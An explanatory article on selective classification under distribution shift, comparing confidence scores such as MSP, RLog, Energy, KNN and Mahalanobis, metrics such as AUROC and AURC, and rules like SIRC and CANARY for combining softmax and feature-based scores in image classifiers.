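# Combining several confidence scores into one abstention rule for selective classification under distribution shift

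## Selective classification, distribution shift and how abstention is measured

A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "dog" or "rabbit" for photographs of pets. An ordinary classifier labels every input, even a blurred photograph or a photograph of something not on the list. A selective classifier may abstain instead. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) gives the example of a medical system that diagnoses the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to doctors.

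A selective classifier uses a confidence score to decide whether to answer or abstain. It computes this number for each input, and a higher value means more confidence. Some scores use the probabilities that a neural network assigns to its labels, while others use the internal representation of the input from which the network derives those probabilities. The two kinds tend to catch different mistakes, which is the reason for combining them into one rule. Whether the combination helps depends on how new inputs differ from the training data and on how one measures success.

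### What the network computes

A neural network processes an input x in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The output of the last hidden layer is the vector of penultimate features, z. A final layer with weights W and biases b turns these features into one number per class. These numbers are the logits:

v = Wz + b

The softmax function then converts the logits into positive numbers that sum to one, so that they can serve as probabilities:

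πᵢ = exp(vᵢ) / Σₖ exp(vₖ)

The classifier's answer is the class with the largest πᵢ. With logits of 4, 2 and 0 for cat, dog and rabbit, the softmax outputs are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, so the answer is "cat".

A classifier discards information when it converts features to logits, and again when it converts logits to probabilities. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 14, 12 and 10 give the same probabilities as 4, 2 and 0. The step from features to logits loses more. ResNet-50, a standard image network, has 2,048 penultimate features. With 200 classes, those features can vary in at least 1,848 independent directions without changing any logit. An unusual input may stand out in one of those directions and still produce ordinary-looking probabilities.

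### A classifier, a score and a threshold

A selective classifier consists of a classifier f, a confidence score S and a threshold t. It returns f(x) if S(x) ≥ t and abstains otherwise. Let g(x) be 1 when the system answers and 0 when it abstains, and let ℓ be the loss, which most of the literature sets to 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Two quantities then describe performance, here in the form that Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, use:

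coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / E[g(x)]

E stands for the average over inputs x and their true labels y. On a test set, coverage is the share of inputs on which the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. A higher threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers risk if the wrong answers have low scores.

Suppose a classifier gets seven of ten inputs right and, when the inputs are ranked by score from highest to lowest, the three wrong answers are at ranks 3, 6 and 9. At 70% coverage the system answers on ranks 1 to 7. Two of those seven answers are wrong, so the selective risk is 2/7, or 29%. Swapping the scores of the inputs at ranks 6 and 8 doesn't change the classifier's answers, but it leaves only one wrong answer in the top seven and lowers the risk to 1/7, or 14%. Swapping the scores at ranks 3 and 10 as well puts all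 three wrong answers in the bottom three ranks, which reduces the risk at 70% coverage to zero.

No order can do better than this last one. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) gives the general limit. For a classifier with overall accuracy a, a perfect order gives an accuracy of 1 at every coverage c up to a, and a/c beyond it. Here a is 0.7, so at 80% coverage at least one answer in eight must be wrong, whichever confidence score is used. The limit assumes that labels contain no inherent ambiguity, so real systems will usually stay below it.

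### New classes and new appearances

The training data come from a distribution of inputs and labels, and an input from the same distribution is in-distribution (ID). The distribution may shift when the classifier is in use. Two kinds of shift matter for abstention, and they call for different treatment.

In a new-class shift, the inputs belong to none of the training classes, so any label the classifier assigns them is wrong. Xia and Bouganis (2024), in *Augmenting the Softmax with Additional Confidence Scores for Improved Selective Classification*, give the example of a photograph of a car shown to a classifier for types of pet. Most authors call this kind of shift semantic shift and the inputs out-of-distribution (OOD), though Liang and colleagues use the term "label shift" for the former.

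In a covariate shift, the classes stay the same but the inputs look different. Heng and Soh give the example of a classifier that learned from photographs of cats and then receives paintings of cats. Accuracy usually drops, but many answers remain right, and rejecting every painting would discard them. Heng and Soh expect this kind of shift to matter more as vision-language models spread, because users of these models can add a missing class to the list of labels.

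How different an input looks is a poor guide to the type of shift. One of Xia and Bouganis's test sets contains new classes that closely resemble the training classes, such as crickets when the network was trained on grasshoppers. A painted cat looks far less like the training images than a cricket does, but only the cat can be classified correctly, because the network has a class for cats and none for crickets.

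### Which inputs to reject

With new-class shift alone, every input falls into one of three groups: correct ID (in-distribution and classified correctly), wrong ID (in-distribution but misclassified) and OOD (out-of-distribution). OOD detection separates OOD inputs from all ID inputs, whereas selective classification with out-of-distribution data (SCOD) separates correct ID inputs from the other two groups.

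OOD detection and SCOD differ only in how they treat ID inputs that the classifier gets wrong, but the difference can be large. Suppose that 100 inputs consist of 60 ID inputs that the classifier gets right, 20 ID inputs that it gets wrong and 20 OOD inputs. A perfect OOD detector accepts all 80 ID inputs, so a quarter of the answers are wrong. A perfect SCOD score ranks the 60 correct ID inputs first, so the system can answer all of them without error. Liang and colleagues add that a real OOD detector is imperfect and will also reject some ID inputs that the classifier gets right.

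Improving a score's OOD detection can make it worse at rejecting wrong answers on ID inputs. Xia and Bouganis point out that OOD detection improves when OOD inputs score lower, further from correctly classified ID inputs, but also when misclassified ID inputs score higher, closer to the correct ones. The second change makes misclassified inputs harder to reject. They found this second change in a widely used OOD detector on a ResNet-50. The detector beat the softmax baseline at OOD detection because it mixed misclassified ID inputs with correct ones, while hardly moving OOD inputs relative to the correct ones.

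Covariate-shifted inputs do not fit into the three groups, since they are not ID but the classifier can still label them correctly. Heng and Soh avoid this problem by dividing inputs only by whether the classifier labels them correctly, regardless of where they come from. A painting of a cat that the classifier recognises should therefore be accepted. For new-class shift, this gives the same division as SCOD.

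### Putting a cost on each mistake

A wrong diagnosis for an ordinary patient and a diagnosis based on a scan of the wrong organ may not be equally harmful. Xia and Bouganis therefore give the two mistakes separate costs. An accepted input costs

- 0 if it is correct ID,
- β if it is wrong ID,
- 1 − β if it is OOD,

where β lies between 0 and 1. A second number, α, is the share of ID inputs in the stream that the system receives, so OOD inputs make up 1 − α. Selective risk is then the average cost over accepted inputs. Written out by group, it is

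risk = [αβ · P(accepted and wrong | ID) + (1 − α)(1 − β) · P(accepted | OOD)] / P(accepted)

The operator can choose β, because it expresses a judgement about harm. At β = 0.5 both mistakes count equally, and the risk is half the error rate among the answers. The operator has no control over α because it depends on the inputs the system receives, and Xia and Bouganis expect operators to know very little about it in advance.

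Not knowing α, the share of inputs that are ID, matters because selective risk depends on it. Suppose that, at a given threshold, a system answers 75% of ID inputs correctly and 5% incorrectly, abstains on the other 20%, and answers 30% of OOD inputs. With β = 0.5 and α = 0.9, the selective risk is 0.05. If α falls to 0.5, the risk rises to 0.16 with the same classifier, score and threshold. A risk figure is therefore hard to interpret without its α, and the same scores may rank differently in two papers that mix ID and OOD test inputs in different proportions.

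### Three metrics and their blind spots

Researchers usually want to compare scores without committing to one threshold or one pair of penalties for errors and abstentions. They also need to hold the classifier fixed, since otherwise a gain may come from better answers rather than a better score. They mostly use three metrics for these comparisons.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen, correctly classified ID input scores above a randomly chosen input that the system should reject. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The ten-input example has 7 right answers and 3 wrong ones, which form 21 right-wrong pairs. With the wrong answers at ranks 3, 6 and 9, the right answer ranks higher in 12 of the 21 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.57.

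Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) object in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that AUROC ignores the classifier's accuracy. A classifier that gets nine out of ten inputs wrong still has an AUROC of 1 if its one correct answer has the highest score. Xia and Bouganis calculate one AUROC for misclassified ID inputs and another for OOD inputs, and note that the pooled AUROC is a weighted average of the two that depends on α. The pooled AUROC can therefore rise when a score gets better at detecting OOD inputs but worse at detecting misclassified ID inputs.

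FPR@95, the false positive rate at 95% recall, is the share of inputs due for rejection that are accepted when the threshold is set to keep 95% of correct ID inputs. It is closer to practice than AUROC and often makes a system look worse. In Xia and Bouganis's tests, a ResNet-50 with an error rate of 19.0% had an AUROC of 0.90 for correct against wrong ID inputs, using the largest softmax output (MSP, the maximum softmax probability) as the score. At the FPR@95 threshold, 52% of the wrong answers were accepted. On ID inputs alone, this gives 87% coverage and a selective risk of 11.4%, a fairly modest improvement on the 19.0% error rate without abstention.

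FPR@95 measures performance at only one threshold. The lowest-scoring correct ID inputs determine that threshold, so a change that affects only those few inputs can shift FPR@95 substantially. A score that performs best at this threshold may be worse than others at 70% coverage. Like AUROC, FPR@95 also does not account for accuracy or cost.

AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, and lower is better. Unlike the other two, it depends on the classifier's accuracy. This makes it useful for judging a whole system, but a low AURC may reflect a good classifier with a mediocre confidence score. AURC also weights errors unevenly. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) shows that it equals a weighted average of the losses, in which each input has the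 weight −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of inputs that score no higher. The weight grows without limit towards the top of the ranking. In a sample of ten, the paper's finite-sample formula gives the top-ranked input a weight of 2.93 and the bottom one 0.1, so an error at the top counts 29 times as much as one at the bottom.

The table applies the metrics to four orders of the same ten answers.

| Ranks of the three wrong answers | Risk at 70% coverage | AUROC | AURC |
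|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 6, 9 | 2/7 | 0.57 | 0.229 |
| 8, 9, 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.065 |
| 1, 9, 10 | 1/7 | 0.67 | 0.324 |
| 5, 7, 8 | 2/7 | 0.67 | 0.166 |

The last two rows have the same AUROC. At 70% coverage, the order with an error at rank 1 has one wrong answer, compared with two for the other, yet its AURC is almost twice as high. Traub and colleagues regard this as a flaw and propose dividing the accepted errors by the total number of inputs, including rejected ones, before averaging over thresholds. The two orders then tie at 0.13. In their benchmark of six data sets and 13 scores, this change substantially altered the ranking of the scores on five of the data sets. Someone who intends to answer only on the few most confident inputs may still prefer AURC's weights. For such uses, Liang and colleagues also report the area only up to a chosen coverage.

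Papers also define coverage differently. Liang and colleagues measure it as the fraction of all inputs that the system answers. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) uses the fraction of ID inputs answered, although its selective risk counts every accepted OOD input as an error. With equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs, a system that answers every ID input and no OOD inputs has 50% coverage by the first definition and 100% by the second.

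Li and colleagues also show that separate results for ID and OOD inputs can disagree about which model is better. They trained two small networks on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, one by the standard method and one with CutMix, which pastes pieces of training images into one another. The standard network had the better AURC on ID inputs, but the CutMix network was better at detecting handwritten digits as OOD. The standard network did better on their joint metrics. These metrics use two scores with a threshold each, accept an input only if it passes both, and take the best result over pairs of thresholds. Two scores can therefore never do worse than one, because a score with a low enough threshold accepts every input. This guarantee depends on choosing the thresholds using the OOD test inputs, which no operator can do before deployment.

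A rule that merges the scores into one number has no such guarantee. Rabanser and Papernot attribute the gap between a real selective classifier and the perfect order to label noise, the limits of the classifier, ranking errors, small samples, and a remainder that includes distribution shift. Adding a score doesn't change the classifier's answers, so it can only change the ranking. Rescaling a single score with a strictly increasing function leaves the ranking the same. A second score can reorder the inputs, but it may move a wrong answer above a right one as easily as the reverse, so the question is when it improves the order in which the system accepts inputs.

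## What each confidence score detects and misses

Eight scores recur in work on combined abstention rules. Two use the softmax probabilities, two use the logits and four use the penultimate features. None requires changing the network, so they differ only in how they rank inputs and how much extra computation they need.

### Scores from the softmax probabilities

MSP is the largest softmax output:

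MSP = maxₖ πₖ

The network already computes the maximum softmax probability (MSP) to choose its answer, so using it as a confidence score takes no extra computation. MSP is low when the network spreads probability across several classes, as with a photograph that could show either a wolf or a husky. Many ordinary errors occur on such inputs. Heng and Soh prove that no other score can rank inputs better if MSP equals the probability of a right answer for every input. Modern networks often fail to meet this condition, usually called calibration.

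MSP is less suited to detecting OOD inputs because the softmax outputs always sum to one over the known classes, and none of them stands for "something else". If a photograph of a car produces a much larger logit for "dog" than for the other classes, its MSP can be as high as that of a photograph of a dog.

Negative entropy uses all the probabilities instead of only the largest:

−H = Σₖ πₖ log πₖ

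Negative entropy has a maximum of 0, reached when one class has all the probability. Suppose two inputs both have a maximum softmax probability (MSP) of 0.5. For the first, one other class has the remaining 0.5. For the second, fifty other classes have 0.01 each. MSP ranks the two inputs equally, but negative entropy is −0.69 for the first and −2.65 for the second. An out-of-distribution input that resembles no class in particular may well spread its probability like the second, so entropy should detect slightly more of these inputs than MSP does. It also takes almost no compute.

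### Scores from the logits

RLog (short for "raw logits") is the gap between the largest and second-largest logits:

RLog = v₍₁₎ − v₍₂₎

RLog also equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two largest probabilities, so it doesn't depend on how the remaining probability is divided. In the example with an MSP of 0.5, RLog is 0 for the input with one rival and 3.9 for the input with fifty weak ones. Entropy ranks the two inputs in the opposite order.

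Liang and colleagues proposed RLog for deep networks because the scale of the logits affects how MSP ranks inputs. For example, suppose one input's second-largest logit is 1 below its largest, with all others far lower, and another input has four logits that are each 1.5 below its largest. Their MSPs are 0.73 and 0.53. Multiplying every logit by four doesn't change the predicted classes, but it changes the MSPs to 0.982 and 0.990, which reverses their order. RLog ranks the second input higher at both scales. In a simulation with four overlapping classes and the best possible classifier, Liang and colleagues multiplied the logits by factors from 0.1 to 4. The risk-coverage curves for MSP and entropy changed with the factor and approached the RLog curve as the factor increased.

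Heng and Soh show that RLog is also an optimal score if the network is calibrated and puts almost all the probability on two classes. In their tests with the image classifier EVA on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, RLog had an AURC of 0.023 and MSP had 0.033. On a data set of product reviews, MSP was slightly better, with 0.122 against RLog's 0.124.

Energy combines all the logits without normalising them:

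Energy = log Σₖ exp(vₖ)

Energy is a smooth version of the largest logit. Logits of 4, 2 and 0 give an Energy of 4.14, while 14, 12 and 10 give 14.14, although the softmax probabilities are identical. Energy should therefore detect inputs that produce only weak evidence for every class, with almost no extra computation. It is a poor measure of whether one class clearly beats the others. Logits of 10, 10 and 0 give an Energy of 10.7 even though the top two classes are tied, while logits of 6, 0 and 0 give only 6.0, although the first class has a probability of 0.995.

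### Scores from the features

The feature norm is the sum of the absolute values of the features:

‖z‖₁ = Σⱼ |zⱼ|

The feature norm measures how strongly the input activates the last hidden layer as a whole, and computing it takes a single sum. An image without the patterns that the network has learned to recognise should activate the layer weakly.

The Residual score measures how far the feature vector lies outside the directions in which the training features vary most. If the training features formed a nearly flat sheet in three dimensions, the Residual score would be the negative height of a new point above or below the sheet:

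Residual = −‖z_⊥‖₂

Here z_⊥ is the part of the feature vector outside the main subspace. For networks with more than 1,500 features, Xia and Bouganis use a main subspace of 1,000 dimensions, which leaves 1,048 dimensions for the residual on ResNet-50. Finding the subspace requires one pass over the training data. Each input then needs one projection, which takes about two million multiplications.

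The KNN score compares the input with individual training examples:

KNN = −‖ẑ − ẑ₍ₖ₎‖₂

Here ẑ is the feature vector divided by its length, and ẑ₍ₖ₎ is its k-th nearest neighbor among the stored training vectors, which are also divided by their lengths. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 − 2cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so the KNN score depends only on the direction of the features and does not simply repeat the information in their norm.

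KNN requires choosing k and how many vectors to store. Xia and Bouganis store 12,500 vectors for 200 classes, about 62 per class, and set k to 10. Comparing one input with all of them takes about 26 million multiplications. This is more computation than any of the other seven scores needs, but still well under 1% of what ResNet-50 uses to process an image. With a very small k, one odd training example can make an unusual input appear familiar. With a large k and few stored vectors, the k-th neighbour may belong to another class. Liang and colleagues, who had only about five images per class to fit such scores, found KNN very sensitive to k and got their best results with k = 2.

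The Mahalanobis score is the negative distance to the nearest class mean, adjusted for how much the features normally vary:

Mahalanobis = −minᵢ (z − μᵢ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μᵢ)

Here μᵢ is the average feature vector of class i, and Σ is a covariance matrix shared by all classes. If the features have a variance of 100 in one direction and 1 in another, a 10-unit deviation along the first direction adds 1 to the distance, while the same deviation along the second adds 100. The score therefore depends heavily on directions in which the training features hardly vary, which are largely the directions that Residual measures. On ResNet-50, computing the score requires storing a matrix of about four million numbers, but no training examples.

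### Single scores on ResNet-50

Xia and Bouganis trained five ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-200, a subset of 200 ImageNet classes, and tested them on ten sets of OOD images. The table gives the average AUROC of seven scores (they did not test RLog), multiplied by 100, so a random score would get 50. Each column shows how well the scores rank correctly classified ID inputs above the inputs named in the column heading.

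| Score | Wrong ID | OOD, mean of ten sets | Similar new classes | Nature photographs | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.41 | 91.50 | 85.59 | 94.23 | 89.33 |
| Negative entropy | 90.07 | 92.33 | 85.91 | 94.90 | 90.47 |
| Energy | 82.05 | 92.70 | 81.96 | 94.13 | 94.93 |
| Feature norm | 48.06 | 79.19 | 52.27 | 85.65 | 97.36 |
| Residual | 47.59 | 58.43 | 44.30 | 40.07 | 91.31 |
| KNN | 68.60 | 90.22 | 68.27 | 84.85 | 99.68 |
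| Mahalanobis | 49.96 | 61.50 | 46.57 | 47.42 | 94.08 |

MSP and entropy rank ordinary errors far better than any feature-based score. On OOD inputs, KNN has a slightly lower average than MSP, but each does much better than the other on some kinds of image. At the threshold that keeps 95% of correct ID inputs, MSP accepts 57% of the noise images and KNN only 1%. On the iNaturalist nature photographs, MSP accepts 33% and KNN 66%. Two scores that fail on different images are good candidates for combination, even if neither is better overall.

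The Residual score is worse than chance on the nature photographs. Their feature vectors usually lie closer to the main subspace than those of correctly classified ID images, so Residual ranks them as more trustworthy. Mahalanobis also fails on these images but succeeds on noise, which is expected because the two scores depend on similar directions. Both scores work much better on some other architectures.

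For every score except MSP and entropy, the AUROC for similar new classes is within about four points of the AUROC for wrong ID inputs. Like an ordinary misclassified image, a cricket shown to a network trained on grasshoppers but not crickets seems hard to detect because its features are not unusual enough. On these images, no feature score comes close to MSP.

High softmax confidence can be misleading. Liang and colleagues mixed ImageNet photographs with photographs from other classes and tested several scores on EVA. For most scores, including MSP, entropy and Energy, selective risk rose again as coverage approached zero, almost to its level at full coverage, because the inputs with the highest scores included many that the model got wrong. RLog and KNN did not have this problem.

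### Why Energy can improve OOD detection and harm selective classification

Energy has the highest average on OOD inputs in the table, but its AUROC on wrong ID inputs is eight points below MSP's. It is also the detector that beat MSP at detecting the OOD nature photographs in the earlier example.

The AUROC for OOD detection has two parts. Let e be the error rate on ID inputs and let A(a, b) be the probability that an input from group a scores above one from group b. Then

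A(ID, OOD) = (1 − e) · A(correct, OOD) + e · A(wrong, OOD)

Here e is 0.19. If a new score raises A(wrong, OOD) from 0.60 to 0.75 and leaves A(correct, OOD) unchanged, the AUROC for OOD detection rises by almost 0.03, even though the only change is higher confidence on misclassified inputs. This does not improve selective classification and may make it worse.

On the nature photographs, Energy and MSP rank correct ID inputs above OOD inputs almost equally well, with AUROCs of 94.1 and 94.2. Energy's advantage in OOD detection must therefore come from the second term. With equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs, the figures in the table give pooled SCOD AUROCs of 92.2 for Energy and 93.6 for MSP.

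The comparison is closer over all ten OOD sets. The same calculation gives 91.0 for Energy and 91.3 for MSP, and Energy moves ahead once OOD inputs exceed about 57% of the stream. On FPR@95, Energy is already ahead with equal numbers of in-distribution and OOD inputs, at 39% against 43% for MSP. Whether SCOD performance suffers therefore depends on the kind of OOD input, how common such inputs are and the metric.

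### Whether features carry information about correctness

Xia and Bouganis choose the feature norm, Residual and KNN to combine with a softmax score because they assume these scores detect OOD inputs but cannot separate correctly classified ID inputs from misclassified ones. They reason that the scores do not use the final layer, which determines the predicted class. The AUROCs for the feature norm (48.06) and Residual (47.59) are close to chance, which fits this assumption, but the AUROC for KNN (68.60) is well above chance.

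An AUROC close to 50 doesn't prove that a score is useless as an addition to another score. Xia and Bouganis combined MSP with Residual through SIRC, a rule that limits the influence of the second score unless it is unusually low. The AUROC on wrong ID inputs was 90.43, compared with 90.41 for MSP alone, even though Residual is slightly worse than random on its own and should have lowered the figure.

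To find out why, they fitted logistic classifiers with MSP and Residual as inputs. On ResNet-50, giving Residual a little weight separated correct from wrong answers slightly better than MSP alone. Residual does poorly by itself because some correctly classified inputs with a high MSP have very low Residual scores. These inputs reduce its AUROC, but they do little harm in a combination because their high MSP keeps them near the top of the ranking.

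Residual gave a very small benefit, and even that may be an overestimate because Xia and Bouganis fitted the classifiers on the test images. It gave no benefit on another network, DenseNet-121, and no secondary score helped consistently across architectures. All the improvements were within the variation between training runs. Xia and Bouganis conclude that one should choose a secondary score only for its ability to detect OOD inputs.

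Results on other networks are stronger evidence that features carry information about correctness. Heng and Soh report a normalised AURC, which is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a ranking no better than random. On EVA with ordinary ImageNet photographs, it was 0.32 for both KNN and Mahalanobis and 0.26 for MSP, so the distances removed about two thirds of the avoidable risk. When the test set also contained sketches of the same classes, both distances did better than MSP, at 0.27 against 0.32. This may be partly because sketches are both far from the training photographs and harder to classify. Heng and Soh obtain further gains by comparing distances to correctly and incorrectly classified training examples.

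### A distance to the predicted class

The scores from Xia and Bouganis's list do not account for the predicted class. If an input is close to many training examples of huskies, KNN would give it a high score even if the network labels it a wolf. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) examine whether a distance to the predicted class adds more to MSP. They call their method CANARY.

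Shin and Kim start from a geometric argument. At any given input, a very small change in the features affects MSP only if it has a component along one direction, the gradient of MSP. The vision transformer ViT-B/16 has 768 features, so small changes in the other 767 directions have almost no effect, even if the logits preserve all the information in the features. However, almost any single-number score has the same property, including a distance. The argument shows that the features could contain information MSP lacks, but not that this information helps to identify errors. They accept this limit and treat whether it helps as an empirical question.

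Their main experiment varies three choices in a feature score's design: which directions to measure, how to measure distance, and whether to compare the input with all training examples or only with those of the predicted class. The last choice mattered most when they used the score alone. On ViT-B/16, it changed the AUROC by 5.6 points, compared with 2.1 for the directions and 1.5 for the type of distance. When they combined the score with MSP, the advantage of using only the predicted class fell to about 0.2 points on every network. They argue that distance to the predicted class mostly measures how clearly an input belongs to that class, which MSP already measures. A score's AUROC when used alone is therefore a poor guide to how much it adds to a combination.

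On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong, the distance to the predicted class still improved on MSP for every network. The distance to all training examples helped less, and on ViT-B/16 it made the result worse.

CANARY does combine its score with MSP. It works in four steps:

1. Take the training examples that the network classifies correctly and remove the 512 directions in which their features vary most.
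2. For a new input, measure the distance in the remaining directions to the 100th nearest of these examples in the predicted class.
3. Convert this distance and MSP into percentiles, using correctly classified validation images as the reference, so that a high value means high confidence for both.
4. Add the logarithms of the two percentiles, with a weight w for MSP and 1 − w for the distance.

Shin and Kim choose w on unshifted validation images. For ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, the stored examples take up about 0.6 gigabytes. The extra time on a desktop graphics card is about 50 microseconds for a single image and less than 2 microseconds per image in a batch.

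The distance alone separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 72 to 77 on six networks. MSP scored 85 to 88 on clean validation images for the same networks. On two smaller networks for CIFAR-100, the distance scored only 55 to 57. Features therefore contain some information about correctness on all these networks, but the amount varies and is always less than in MSP.

Shin and Kim then tested the combination on five ImageNet networks under 77 covariate shifts: 15 kinds of image corruption at five severity levels, ImageNet-A, and ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions. The table gives the mean AUROC over the 77 shifts, again multiplied by 100.

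| Network | MSP | SIRC with Residual | CANARY | Weight on MSP (w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 85.37 | 84.71 | 85.45 | 0.95 |
| ResNet-50 | 83.89 | 84.07 | 84.01 | 0.95 |
| Swin-B | 82.98 | 83.16 | 83.77 | 0.80 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 85.31 | 85.33 | 85.76 | 0.80 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 83.18 | 83.17 | 84.06 | 0.70 |

CANARY's average gain over MSP ranges from 0.08 to 0.88 points. It matched or beat MSP's AUROC in 379 of the 385 combinations of network and shift, and its largest loss was 0.02 points. SIRC with Residual did so in only 215 and lost up to 3.9 points. CANARY's largest gains were on ImageNet-R, where it raised the AUROC of EfficientNet-B4 from 81.3 to 84.1. CANARY is therefore a fairly safe addition to MSP under these shifts, although the typical gain is small.

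The gain also depends on how good MSP already is. Shin and Kim compared two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their final stage of training. MSP had a clean AUROC of 87.8 on one and 86.5 on the other. CANARY improved the first by 0.08 points under shift and the second by 0.42. They found the same pattern across nine ImageNet networks but have no mathematical derivation for it.

The combination's AUROC changed by at most 0.21 points as the share of directions removed ranged from 0 to 90%, which fits poorly with the paper's emphasis on the directions left over after the main subspace. On Swin-B, where CANARY gained 0.8 points over MSP, removing no directions instead of 512 made a difference of less than 0.1 points. Shin and Kim explain that the main directions repeat what MSP already contains, so keeping them does no harm. Even so, the comparison with the predicted class seems to contribute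 more than the removal of directions.

CANARY cannot detect an input whose features are typical of the wrong class, because such an input is close to the stored examples of that class. Shin and Kim tested only shifts in which the classes stay the same, so their results don't show whether the distance to the predicted class would also help reject out-of-distribution inputs.

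## The SIRC rule for two or more scores

CANARY converts two scores to percentiles and adds their logarithms. Two older rules combine a feature score and an output score more directly, ViM by adding them and GradNorm by multiplying them. Both are OOD detectors, so their design does not ensure that correct ID inputs score above misclassified ones. Xia and Bouganis designed SIRC (Softmax Information Retaining Combination) to preserve that order while also using a feature score.

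The three rules are easiest to compare by plotting each input as a point, with its primary score on the horizontal axis and its secondary score on the vertical axis. Correct ID inputs lie mostly on the right, because their softmax confidence is high. Misclassified ID inputs lie further left but at about the same height, since the secondary score hardly separates them from the correct ones. OOD inputs tend to lie lower and somewhat to the left. Once the operator picks a threshold, each rule has a boundary of a different shape, and the system answers only on the inputs to the right of it or above it.

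### A weighted sum

ViM is short for virtual-logit matching. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, add one class to a finished network to stand for "none of the known classes". Its logit is the length of the feature vector's residual part multiplied by a constant:

v₀ = α‖z_⊥‖₂

The constant α makes this virtual logit as large, on average over the training data, as the largest real logit. The softmax then gives the virtual class a probability p₀, and a high p₀ marks the input as OOD. Taking the logarithm of the odds leaves the ranking unchanged and makes the rule easier to read:

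log(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) = α‖z_⊥‖₂ − log Σₖ exp(vₖ)

The last term is Energy, and the Residual score is the negative of ‖z_⊥‖₂. With the sign reversed so that higher means more confident, ViM is therefore a weighted sum:

ViM = Energy + α · Residual

Xia and Bouganis study the general form C = S₁ + cS₂, where S₁ is the primary score, S₂ the secondary score and c a weight. The boundary between accepting and abstaining is a straight line, so a one-unit change in S₂ has the same effect on C as a c-unit change in S₁, whether S₂ is ordinary or extremely low.

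This fixed rate of exchange causes a problem for selective classification. Suppose the primary score is MSP, and an OOD input has an MSP of 0.99 and a secondary score six standard deviations below the ID mean. For it to rank level with an input that has an MSP of 0.80 and a secondary score at the ID mean, each deviation must be worth about 0.032 of MSP. But the secondary scores of ordinary ID inputs also differ by a deviation or two. At this weight, an ID input with an MSP of 0.96 and a secondary score one deviation above the mean ranks higher than one with an MSP of 0.99 and a secondary score at the mean, even though the first is four times as likely to be wrong according to the softmax. A smaller weight would preserve the softmax order, but it would also rank the OOD input above the input with an MSP of 0.80.

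On ResNet-50, ViM ranked correct ID inputs above wrong ones with an AUROC of 80.6, against 90.4 for MSP. Most of this loss came from using Energy as the primary score rather than from adding a second score to it, because Energy alone scored 82.1. The addition did more harm at the threshold that keeps 95% of correct ID inputs, where MSP accepted 52% of wrong ID inputs, Energy 70% and ViM 78%.

In a sum, a high score can also cancel out a low one. *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) adds Energy to a feature score after converting both to standard deviations from their mean on the training data. It describes the result as a logical OR, in which an unusually low value of either score can expose an OOD input, but this is true only if the other score is close to its average. If Energy is three standard deviations above its mean and the feature score is three below, the sum is zero, the same as for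 an input with two average scores.

### A product

GradNorm began as a measure of gradients, the quantities that determine how training changes a network's weights. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (2021) asks how strongly the final layer's weights would change if one trained the network to give every class the same probability for an input. For K classes, the gradient for the weight that connects feature j to class i is proportional to

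zⱼ · (πᵢ − 1/K)

Adding up the absolute values over all features and classes splits the total into two factors:

GradNorm = ‖z‖₁ · Σᵢ |πᵢ − 1/K|

The first factor is the feature norm. The second measures how far the softmax output is from uniform. Their product detects OOD inputs better than either factor alone. For a large ResNet trained on ImageNet, the paper reports AUROCs of 74.7 for the feature norm, 81.7 for the output factor and 86.3 for the product, averaged over four OOD sets.

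When two scores are multiplied, raising either one by a given percentage raises the product by the same percentage. If the scores are MSP and the feature norm, an input with an MSP of 0.90 and a feature norm 10% above average ranks the same as an input with an MSP of 0.99 and an average feature norm. The boundary is a hyperbola, and a given change in the feature norm offsets the largest change in MSP where MSP is already high. Correct ID inputs are concentrated there, so this is also where selective classification most depends on the softmax order.

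GradNorm's output factor makes this worse. With 200 classes, the factor is 1.99 when one class has all the probability and 1.98 when two classes have half each. A 1% larger feature norm is therefore enough to rank an even split between "wolf" and "husky" above a prediction with all the probability on one class. GradNorm's AUROC on wrong ID inputs was only 60.2 on ResNet-50.

Xia and Bouganis also object that a product depends on where the secondary score's zero is. If two inputs have secondary scores of 10 and 12, the second gets a 20% advantage. Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change which inputs are unusual, but it reduces the advantage to less than 2%. Negative scores such as Residual and KNN would reverse the softmax order. With a Residual of −2 for both inputs, an MSP of 0.9 gives a product of −1.8 and an MSP of 0.5 gives −1.0, so the less certain input ranks higher.

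### SIRC's assumptions and formula

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, first proposed SIRC with the feature norm and Residual as secondary scores. They make four assumptions:

1. The primary score is higher for correct ID inputs than for misclassified ID inputs and OOD inputs.
2. The primary score has a maximum, S₁ᵐᵃˣ.
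3. The secondary score cannot separate correct from misclassified ID inputs well, but it is lower for OOD inputs than for ID inputs.
4. The secondary score helps to separate OOD from ID inputs beyond what the primary score already does.

MSP has a maximum of 1 and negative entropy has a maximum of 0. Energy and RLog have no maximum, so neither can serve as SIRC's primary score in its usual form.

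Before deployment, an operator can use labelled ID data to check whether the primary score separates right from wrong answers and whether the secondary score fails to. The operator cannot check whether OOD inputs will have low secondary scores, because that depends on inputs not yet seen. On ResNet-50, the third assumption fails for KNN, which partly separates right from wrong answers, and for Residual on the nature photographs.

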